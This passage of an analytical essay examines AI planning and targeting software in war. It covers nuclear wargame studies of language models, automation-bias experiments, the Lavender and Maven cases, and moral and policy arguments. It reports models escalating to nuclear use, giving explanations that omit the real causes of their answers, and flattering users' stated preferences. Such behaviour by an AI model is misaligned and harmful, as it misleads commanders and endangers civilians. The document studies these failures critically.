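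Those models are now obsolete. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Their options included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. The deadline games also had different storylines, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. The result is still relevant to planning because military orders often set deadlines.

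Payne had the models play against each other to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put them in a role closer to an adviser's. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, the contractor behind Thunderforge. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to recommend one option from a fixed list in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. With variations in the wording and the country advised, this produced about 380,000 answers.

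Each model answered every prompt five times. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers matched on only 43 per cent of prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. A commander who asks once has no sign that a second answer might be different. Models also recommended a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

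Even the language of the prompt can change the advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in a board game. A nuclear strike guaranteed victory, the opponent could not retaliate, and the prompt never mentioned civilians. When the country was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 40 per cent of English runs and no Japanese runs. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

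GPT-5.2 was tested in all three of these nuclear studies. It launched in at least 93 per cent of Touchent's runs but recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers to the escalation questions from Jensen and colleagues. Both tests required a single decision, so the gap is most likely due to other differences in set-up. In Touchent's prompt, the model's leaders expected it to win and there was no risk of retaliation.

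Simulations therefore can't establish how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. They can show which changes to a prompt alter a particular model's answer, which helps anyone writing instructions for a planning system. A system in a headquarters will have its own instructions, documents and tools, and officers who argue with it. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system separately. Their study had no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether the models' advice was better or worse than human advisers'.

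### What an overseer cannot see

A commander or lawyer reviewing a recommendation may see only a few options, their scores and an explanation. Even a reviewer without automation bias will find it hard to question information that isn't on the screen.

The hardest thing to notice is still a third river crossing that nobody proposed. Suppose a ferry crossing downstream would score 8 for speed, 7 for own-force safety and 8 for civilian safety. It would total 7.7 with either set of weights and beat both A and B, but debating the weights would not reveal it.

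Jensen and colleagues checked for missing options by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 19 per cent of answers about escalation and 39 per cent of other answers. Most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to an option already listed. In arms control, however, the list had offered only cooperation or refusal, and all 14 answers that rejected both options called for cooperation on certain conditions. Those conditions might decide whether a government could accept an agreement.

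Old data can be just as hard to spot. Option B's score of 9 for civilian safety might come from a week-old image of an empty riverbank where displaced families have since camped. If the correct score is now 4, B's total under the second set of weights falls from 6.9 to 4.9, below A's 6.0. The screen will keep showing 9 until someone updates the data, and the reviewer has no reason to doubt that score unless the display includes the date of the image.

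Fresh data do not fully solve the problem because, as Viveros Álvarez points out, AI forecasts rely on past behaviour rather than current circumstances. In two of Payne's games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint and predicted that it would hold back again, just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating nuclear attack. A simulated accident made both attacks larger than GPT-5.2 intended, but the moves it intended were still far more extreme than its record suggested.

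A recommendation can be well written without being supported by evidence. In the study by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-4-Base's reasons for a nuclear attack included "We have it! Let's use it.", which any officer would reject. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4's output said that limited nuclear use would show resolve "while keeping the door open for de-escalation". This sounds like a competent staff paper, but opponents in those games de-escalated only 18 per cent of the time after such strikes. The stated reason also may not be what produced the answer. Chupilkin cites earlier research in which models' explanations left out cues that had influenced their answers, so asking a model for its reasons is not a reliable check.

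The same paper cites evidence that models adjust their answers to match users' beliefs. If a commander types "I favour the attack through the town" and asks for an assessment, a favourable reply may reflect the commander's stated preference rather than the facts about the river. Asking the model to stage a debate may not help. Lamparth and colleagues had their models simulate discussions among six advisers, who rarely disagreed even when instructed to debate. Describing the whole team as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices. Newer models may simulate debate more convincingly, but a commander could still mistake one model's output for the agreement of six independent officers.

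## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Some mistakes appear on the screen, such as a bus labeled "launcher", so a reviewer has a chance to stop them. Automation bias makes this less likely because it can lead people to act on a wrong output (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the system gave no warning (an error of omission). People can also trust software too little. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion for rejecting a program's advice despite evidence that the program is more reliable than one's own judgment.

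Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both led to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile systems misidentified aircraft and three people died. The units usually defaulted to the automated settings. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Simply telling officers to distrust their computers might prevent accidents like those with the Patriots but make one like the Vincennes shootdown more likely.

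### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds, then ten more in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to decide and some of the aircraft's features were hidden.

In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

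Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, and sometimes they were right to do so. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. A short course on AI might therefore make officers more deferential than no course at all, but the survey did not test this, because it compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

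In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it, and civilians 18.2 per cent.

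Training may explain the difference, but the cadets also knew more about AI and were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right against 52 per cent. A clear gap remains after adjusting for both, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training caused it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, which would make undue distrust much more common than undue trust. These figures are probably too high. The 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or about 519 rounds. The analysis used 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some people may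 have kept their answers out of self-confidence rather than distrust of the AI.

### Soldiers and targeting software

Two experiments put military participants closer to a decision to fire. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a replica of a real targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Yahli Shereshevsky, an Israeli legal scholar who worked on the study, summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

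The comparison shows whose recommendations soldiers prefer to act on, but not whether they can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. An officer who is equally suspicious of everything the software produces will reject some right targets as well as some wrong ones.

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues directly tested the effect of right and wrong labels. They had 81 Australian cadets each watch 12 video clips in 2024 and decide whether to fire a remote weapon at someone approaching friendly troops. Some clips had labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets decided correctly.

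The cadets may have ignored the labels because the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. A group of 81 is also too small to rule out a modest effect. Most importantly, the cadets could see for themselves whether the person was holding a rifle or a camera, which an officer reading a list of coordinates in a headquarters often can't do.

### From aircraft to war plans

There is less research on strategic decisions. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated nine versions of a fictional AI technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

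Trust was 0.11 higher for the most precise versions than for the least precise, and 0.09 lower for fully autonomous versions than for those that kept some human control. International regulation raised trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Civilian deaths had the largest effect. Trust was 0.31 lower when the technology caused the highest number of deaths the survey included than when it caused at most two.

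Those preferences are sensible, but they don't show whether the officers would notice a bad recommendation. The survey gave them the technology's precision and the number of civilians it killed, both of which a planner has to estimate. The scenario also described the Army adopting "a new AI-enabled military technology" in a large war, for tasks such as strikes and collecting intelligence. Lushenko argues that the same attitudes probably apply to strategic decisions, but suggests that future surveys could ask about those decisions explicitly.

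The aircraft task is a fair model of one part of planning, the work of a junior analyst who checks whether the object in a satellite image is a launcher. But the survey participants could compare the picture with a guide to the aircraft's features. No such guide exists for a campaign plan, and nobody can check a forecast of the enemy's response until the enemy responds. Planners have more time and can consult colleagues, which may make them better reviewers than the survey participants, who had seven seconds.

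None of the experiments tested whether people notice when the software leaves out an option. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) also describes this danger.

The advice in the aircraft surveys was wrong about half the time, and a system that is nearly always right may get less scrutiny. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Improving the software could therefore make reviewers less likely to catch the errors that remain.

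The experiments are useful evidence about junior staff checking individual targets, but they say little about commanders choosing between plans.

### What missed errors add up to

In a hypothetical example, software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers mistakenly reject 5 per cent of the 900 good ones, or 45. The number of wrong recommendations that get through then depends on the share of errors that reviewers catch.

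| | Reviewers catch 60% of errors | Reviewers catch 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations approved | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 40 | 80 |
| Total approved | 895 | 935 |
| Share of approvals that are wrong | 4.5% | 8.6% |

With no review, 10 per cent would be wrong, so the weaker reviewers achieve very little, and they reject 45 good recommendations to stop 20 bad ones. An inspector who looked only at approval rates, 89.5 per cent for one team and 93.5 per cent for the other, could think the teams were about equally careful. To measure how many errors a team catches, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong, for example by planting known mistakes during an exercise.

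The number of mistakes depends on the number of recommendations as well as the error rate. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that identifies 100 targets in a year with software that generates 50 a day. If 4.5 per cent of approved targets are wrong, a force that approves 100 targets a year would make four or five mistakes in that year, while one that approves 50 a day would make that many every two days.

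Shereshevsky is also concerned about lawful targets. The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. Software that removes this limit could lead to far more destruction without anyone breaking the law.

Review also takes time. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each takes 500 reviewer-hours. To finish within 24 hours, a headquarters would need about 21 people working without pause, or 63 people each working one eight-hour shift. At 20 seconds per target, one person could approve the whole list in under six hours.

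Armed forces buy this software partly to save staff. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System with 20 people, performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. If those 20 people had to check 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get less than 29 minutes of one person's time, even if all 20 worked the full 24 hours and had no other duties.

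### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's use of Lavender and the Gospel to recommend targets in Gaza is fairly well established. Lavender marks suspected militants by giving each person a percentage score, according to an account in the NZ Herald. How carefully people checked the results is disputed.

*Black Box Warfare* cites reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign, and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. A reader quotes this passage in a comment below Schneier's article. If both figures were right and every approval took 20 seconds, the entire review would have taken about 206 hours, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour per target.

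Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation and write that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. Sharma reports in *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* that some scholars consider the Gospel only a support tool and believe commanders make the final decision, which is also Israel's official position.

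Kahn and colleagues' explanation is not very reassuring. If commanders accept a low score as sufficient, an officer can follow the rules carefully and still approve many people who are not militants. The cause would be the commanders' decision about acceptable risk rather than automation bias, and training reviewers to be more sceptical might not change that decision.

The NZ Herald also reports that several officers had long feared that the technology had hidden flaws, and that reports to senior leaders did not show how intelligence had been derived. If that is accurate, we can infer less about Gaza from the Israeli experiment, because its participants knew when a recommendation came from software and became more cautious. A commander who doesn't know the source can't make that adjustment. Nobody outside the Israeli military can say how many people died because a reviewer missed one of Lavender's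 mistakes.

### Maven and the school in Minab

In the war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues see such software as a key reason American forces could attack thousands of targets in a short time. The sites they hit included the school in Minab, which was struck on 28 February 2026.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission found grounds to believe the American airstrike was a war crime. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an investigation began in March, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late October. Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from officials who spoke to American journalists.

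A Chinese summary of that reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), gives the fullest account. American intelligence had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images later showed that its use had changed, with brightly coloured walls and a football pitch visible in 2018. Intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

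Officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, lists staffing cuts as another cause. The newsletter's headline overstates the findings, since officials described several failures, most involving people and databases.

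If the officials are right, this was largely an error of omission, in which staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. None of the experiments tested that kind of error. In the West Point study, for example, participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. Nobody appears to have been clearly responsible for checking the age of the data, because the staff expected the software to do it and the supplier says that was not its job.

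The software's role in selecting the school is less certain. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably true, but it doesn't establish what that person could see or how long they had to review it.

### What might help reviewers

Training is the most common proposal. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defences. It recommends combining training with changes to design and procedures, and warns that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. The West Point results are encouraging, but the earlier survey suggests that superficial training could backfire.

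The cadets also changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, against 4.6 per cent when it described the adviser as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the researchers had decided at random whether the advice was right, so the description was unrelated to its accuracy. Telling officers that a product is "tested" will help them only if the tests resembled the task they face.

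These studies provide little direct evidence that giving reviewers more time would help. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined shorter deadlines with more obscured aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Extra time also helps only if reviewers have something useful to do with it. Spending half an hour rereading the database entry for Minab would not have revealed the school, while a quick look at the 2018 images might have.

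More information on the screen can help reviewers, but it can also lead them to approve recommendations they should reject. In the Israeli experiments, extra detail made participants as willing to accept the software's recommendations as those of human officers and, according to the abstract, also led to more thoughtful evaluations. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti to argue that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

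One way to encourage independent checking is to have people form their own view before they see the software's. Everyone in the aircraft experiments did this, which may partly explain why so few cadets followed bad advice, but without a group that saw the advice first, we can't tell how much the order mattered. Planners could sketch their own river crossings before opening the software's list. This would give them a better chance of noticing a crossing the software left out, but it would take up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

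A second reviewer could also help, although none of these experiments tested one. In the invented example, suppose two people review every recommendation and either can reject it. If each independently catches 60 per cent of errors, 16 of the 100 wrong recommendations are approved. About 812 good ones are also approved, so the share of approvals that are wrong falls from 4.5 to 1.9 per cent. However, about 88 good recommendations are rejected instead of 45, and reviewing time doubles, which would require about 42 people working around the clock for 1,000 targets.

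The benefit of a second reviewer depends on that reviewer being independent of the first. A second officer using Central Command's main database would have found the same outdated entry for Minab, but one with access to the analysts' notes from 2019 might have stopped the strike.

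## Moral arguments about relying on machine advice

Better review would let armed forces catch more of their software's mistakes, but some philosophers object to relying on machines in war even when the machines make no mistakes. Most of these philosophers wrote about autonomous weapons. Some of their arguments are weaker when the software only advises and a person decides, but at least one is stronger.

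### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, objected to machines deciding who dies. He wrote that the target of an autonomous weapon has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) quote this and accept that a missile does the same damage whoever launches it. They object to how an autonomous weapon picks its target, because it has no concept of a person and can't weigh the reasons for sparing one.

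Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, note that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a human or a machine kills a combatant. One difficulty is that although soldiers can't appeal to an autonomous weapon for mercy, soldiers under artillery fire can't appeal to the gunners either. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted ones, fail to convey respect for the enemy. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, calls this distinction illusory.

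If software only recommends a target, an officer can still notice a reason to spare that person, which removes much of the objection based on dignity. But the officer has to consider the person and not just the data. Renic and Schwarz quote an American intelligence source who said that analysts in the drone programme referred to a hunted man as a "selector", never by name, before anyone had asked whether killing him was legitimate. A percentage score from Lavender could have the same effect. Dignity is therefore a good reason to require someone to consider each individual on a target list. It has little bearing on a plan to cross a river upstream, which doesn't single anyone out to be killed.

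### Responsibility

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. He argues that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, because an army owes its enemies at least that much respect and grieving relatives are entitled to know who decided and why.

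The programmers may have warned buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and they can't predict everything it will do once it learns from experience. The commander accepted that risk, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. But the more the machine chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that people would take seriously. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for a commander to control but too young to blame.

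Sparrow thought human approval would avoid the problem only until combat became too fast for people. But a version of the problem arises even with human approval. In one of Sparrow's examples, software labels the objects around a fighter jet as friends or enemies, and the pilot uses those labels to decide whether to fire.

If a staff officer with two days to plan a river crossing could have checked the software's work and didn't, blame is fair. If nobody gave the officer the time or data to check, the blame belongs with the officer's superiors. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. That seems fair only if the same person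 can refuse to use the system or restrict it.

Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, discusses a 2016 match of the board game Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo played a move that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000 times. An expert judging the match at first thought the move was bad, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects planning software to show it too, by recommending courses of action that look wasteful or dangerous.

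A commander who rejects such a plan can defend the decision by ordinary military standards but may give up a decisive advantage, while one who accepts it may be unable to explain why it should work. Simpson argues that "blameworthiness gaps" can therefore arise even with a human in the loop. This gap looks narrower than Sparrow's, though, because staking a brigade on an unexplained plan from untested software is reckless, and others can fairly blame the commander for it. If the software had an excellent record on similar problems and the plan still failed, perhaps nobody is to blame, but that is also true of many reasonable risks that go wrong in war.

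### Control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for control, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that if the facts were different, its behaviour would change to match.

One example of failure is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on the test pictures, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. Given a husky in snow, it would have labeled it a wolf. A staff could test planning software similarly by adding a refugee camp to the data at a proposed river crossing. If the score for that crossing stays the same, the software is not responding to something the commander cares about.

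Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a gap in which programmers know a machine's limits but think its use is the commander's business, while commanders accept responsibility but overrate the machine. The officials' account of Maven's role in the Minab strike is uncomfortably close to this gap.

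This version of control avoids Klonowska's objection because it doesn't require separating the machine's influence from the person's own thinking. It is a standard for the people, software and screens together, however many steps lie between a person and the final effect, so it applies to a campaign plan almost as well as to a weapon.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of control leaves open whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. They also accept that control does not make an action right, since a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack is fully in control.

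### Skill

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) warns of "moral deskilling", the loss of moral judgment through lack of use. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who thought that people acquire practical wisdom by exercising it. The argument is stronger for machine advice than for autonomous weapons, because planning software takes over the drafting and comparing of options, which is how junior officers learn to command, while an autonomous missile takes over a few decisions at the end of an attack.

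The best evidence comes from air defence. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, describes how automation turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors, who may have nothing useful to do until they must act within seconds. Bode says such problems contributed to the shooting down of civilian aircraft. Bode also argues that years of operating this way have lowered the degree of human control that armed forces consider acceptable. Nobody seems to have measured a similar decline in planning staffs.

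People can also learn from good advice. Lee Sedol said that AlphaGo's move made him see Go in a new light, although he had become a champion without such a program. The argument supports making officers plan regularly without software, but not banning the software. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, worries less that commanders will lose the ability to judge than that they will use AI as a pretext for surrendering responsibility for their own judgment.

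### Distance and systematic killing

Renic and Schwarz think the debate about autonomous weapons dwells too much on soldiers who kill in rage, when some of the worst violence in history was cold and orderly. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied atrocities and argued that people lose their inhibitions against violence when an authority approves it, when routine leaves them few moments to question it, and when they stop seeing the victims as human. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons encourage all three, because operators defer to the machine, attend to procedure and see people as data.

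Renic and Schwarz draw one example from Vietnam, where American leaders measured progress by counting enemy dead. This rewarded killing, and troops often classified people as enemies on very crude grounds. Another example is the American drone programme, whose targeting standards slipped as strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy". They don't claim that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide, and they accept that much military organisation is harmless.

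Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, extend the argument to Israel's use of the Gospel system. They find little reassurance in human approval of its suggestions, because a system built for speed and scale gives the people approving them few chances to hold back. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) similarly warns that some systems reduce the human role to "nominal input" without legal or moral reflection.

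People chose the targets in Vietnam and in the drone programme, so the danger doesn't depend on a machine firing the weapon, and the argument applies almost as well to target lists. For the same reason, removing the software would not restore restraint in a force that rewards killing. In campaign planning, much depends on how the software measures success. The body count was a planning measure in Vietnam, and the early test of COA-GPT also awarded points for each enemy unit destroyed.

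### The case for taking the advice

The roboticist Ron Arkin has argued that machines could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no anger or fear and don't seek revenge. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) quotes a summary of this view to oppose it. In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller expects combat with machines to become "more ethical and more humane" than combat with human soldiers. Bo replies that the claimed accuracy looks dubious given current wars.

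The moral case for using AI is easier to make for advice than for weapons, because advice can improve a person's judgment without replacing it. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching, and Ramos gave permission to fire. The troops fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, and wants AI to inform such decisions but never to make them.

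Rejecting good machine advice can also harm people. Suppose a staff misidentifies 8 of every 100 targets on its own and 5 with software. A commander who rejects the software to keep the process human would attack three more wrong targets in every hundred, which would be hard to justify to the people living in the area. Filler also recognises that restraint can have ethical drawbacks.

This is a strong argument against a ban but a weaker one against oversight, because someone has to establish that the error rate really is 5 per cent and will stay there in the next war. The force must also not offset the improvement by attacking more targets. If the software lets it strike 300 targets instead of 100, the number of mistaken strikes rises from 8 to 15 despite the lower error rate.

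### Software and the staff officer

Defenders of decision support can also argue that commanders have never seen the raw facts. Staff officers choose what to pass on, favour certain plans and make mistakes, yet nobody considers it immoral to rely on them. If software does the same job better, it is not obvious why relying on it should be judged differently.

The usual argument for preferring human advice is that a commander can question the adviser. An officer who dropped a downstream crossing from a plan can explain why, telephone the engineers and come back with a better reason, while a language model's explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer. However, people also invent reasons after the event, and software has the advantage that it can start again a hundred times with one fact changed, without being influenced by its first plan as an officer would be.

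Punishment matters less than it first appears to, because armies rarely punish honest bad advice and commanders answer for their decisions whoever advised them. A staff officer who hides a report of refugees may still face a court martial, while a force can only withdraw or retrain a program. Software also can't accept responsibility, whereas Ramos told a superior at once that the decision to fire had been Ramos's own. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2025) calls decision-support systems "active participants" rather than passive tools. That fairly describes their influence, but letting them share the blame would be a mistake, because the people involved would then carry less of it.

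Trust in an officer grows over years of working together, and the officer may share the danger if the plan fails. Software can have a test record covering thousands of cases, which few officers have. That record is worth little if the tests were unlike the current war or if an update has since changed the program.

The clearest difference between human and machine advisers is dissent. A good staff officer will interrupt to say that a plan is wrong, and may refuse an unlawful order or resign. Dissent can end an officer's career, so a commander has reason to take it seriously. An objection from software carries no such risk, and language models tend to agree with the user. But officers also often keep quiet to protect their careers, and in Ramos's platoon every human source agreed and was wrong. A program set up to look for contradictions could provide useful dissent, but only if someone has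 asked for it. The comparison supports using software alongside a staff, but not as a replacement for the people who might object.

### Choices that affect whole populations

The arguments from responsibility, control and skill support oversight of all military planning, including plans that name no target. The argument from dignity applies when software helps choose which people to kill. The argument about systematic killing applies there too, and to any plan in which destruction counts as success. None of these arguments fully explains what is troubling about machine advice on whether to go to war, a decision that may kill many thousands of people whom nobody has listed or scored.

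Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, starts from the just war tradition, which considers when and how war can be moral. The tradition holds that a state should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success, because a failed war would cause enormous suffering for nothing. Software that calculates probabilities seems suited to judging that prospect. Renic concedes that humans have a dismal record, since leaders have gone to war out of revenge, fear or frustration and routinely overestimated their chances. In 2022, both Russian and Western experts expected Ukraine to fall quickly.

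Renic objects that the software needs a definition of success, and that choosing one is a moral and political act. For Ukraine, success could mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022 or surviving as an independent state. In Libya in 2011, a program would surely have correctly predicted a swift NATO victory, but that prediction would not have helped anyone who had not asked what would happen to the country afterwards.

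AlphaGo shows why the definition of winning matters. According to Simpson, it chooses a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a large one, which is harmless in a board game. War-planning software that also maximised only the chance of winning would choose a 90 per cent chance of victory with 50,000 deaths over an 89 per cent chance with 5,000. Few people would knowingly accept that trade, but a minister shown only the two percentages wouldn't know to reject it.

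A force that attacks a thousand targets can, at least in principle, measure its errors and correct them. Strategic choices also lack this safeguard, because a government decides on a particular war only once. The people harmed by a mistaken decision don't benefit from advice that is better on average, and many of them had no say in the decision. Lucy Suchman's chapter in *Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) extends the idea of meaningful human control from military operations to democratic governance, which seems the right direction for this problem. Citizens can vote out a minister who misjudged what a war was worth, but they can't vote out a program or the engineer who set its aims.

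Renic recommends keeping some "slack" in these decisions, meaning time for people to argue about law, politics and morality even after the software has finished. This deliberate inefficiency would also give leaders a chance to consider doing nothing, which Renic fears they will neglect because people tend to favour action over inaction. Software could still help challenge a cabinet's overconfidence in a quick victory, but the cabinet would have to decide for itself what victory means and how many lives it is worth.

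## United States policy and legislation

American policy in 2026 has mostly favoured speed over the slack that Renic recommends. Several official texts and bills cover planning software more clearly than the Pentagon's weapons directive, but few of them specify what an officer should check before acting on a recommendation.

### From ethical principles to an "AI-first" force

In February 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five principles requiring military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply both in and outside combat, so they cover software that drafts campaign plans as well as software that guides missiles. Staff must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", understand the technology well enough for their role, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the principles don't set a minimum level of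 review or require any particular official to approve a system. The ability to switch off a planning tool is also little help if a commander hasn't noticed that its advice is wrong.

A framework issued with President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 (NSM-25) told agencies to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. It required trained staff to oversee any software that estimated civilian casualties before a strike. It also barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers. The warning matters for planning because a commander who knows that software produced an assessment can ask for a second source. The law of armed conflict contains no explicit duty of this kind.

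Congress added some checks in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026. According to LawAI, a legal research group, they include a steering committee on the future of AI, a framework for assessing AI models, and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. These provisions address how the Defense Department manages AI in general rather than how a military staff uses a particular recommendation.

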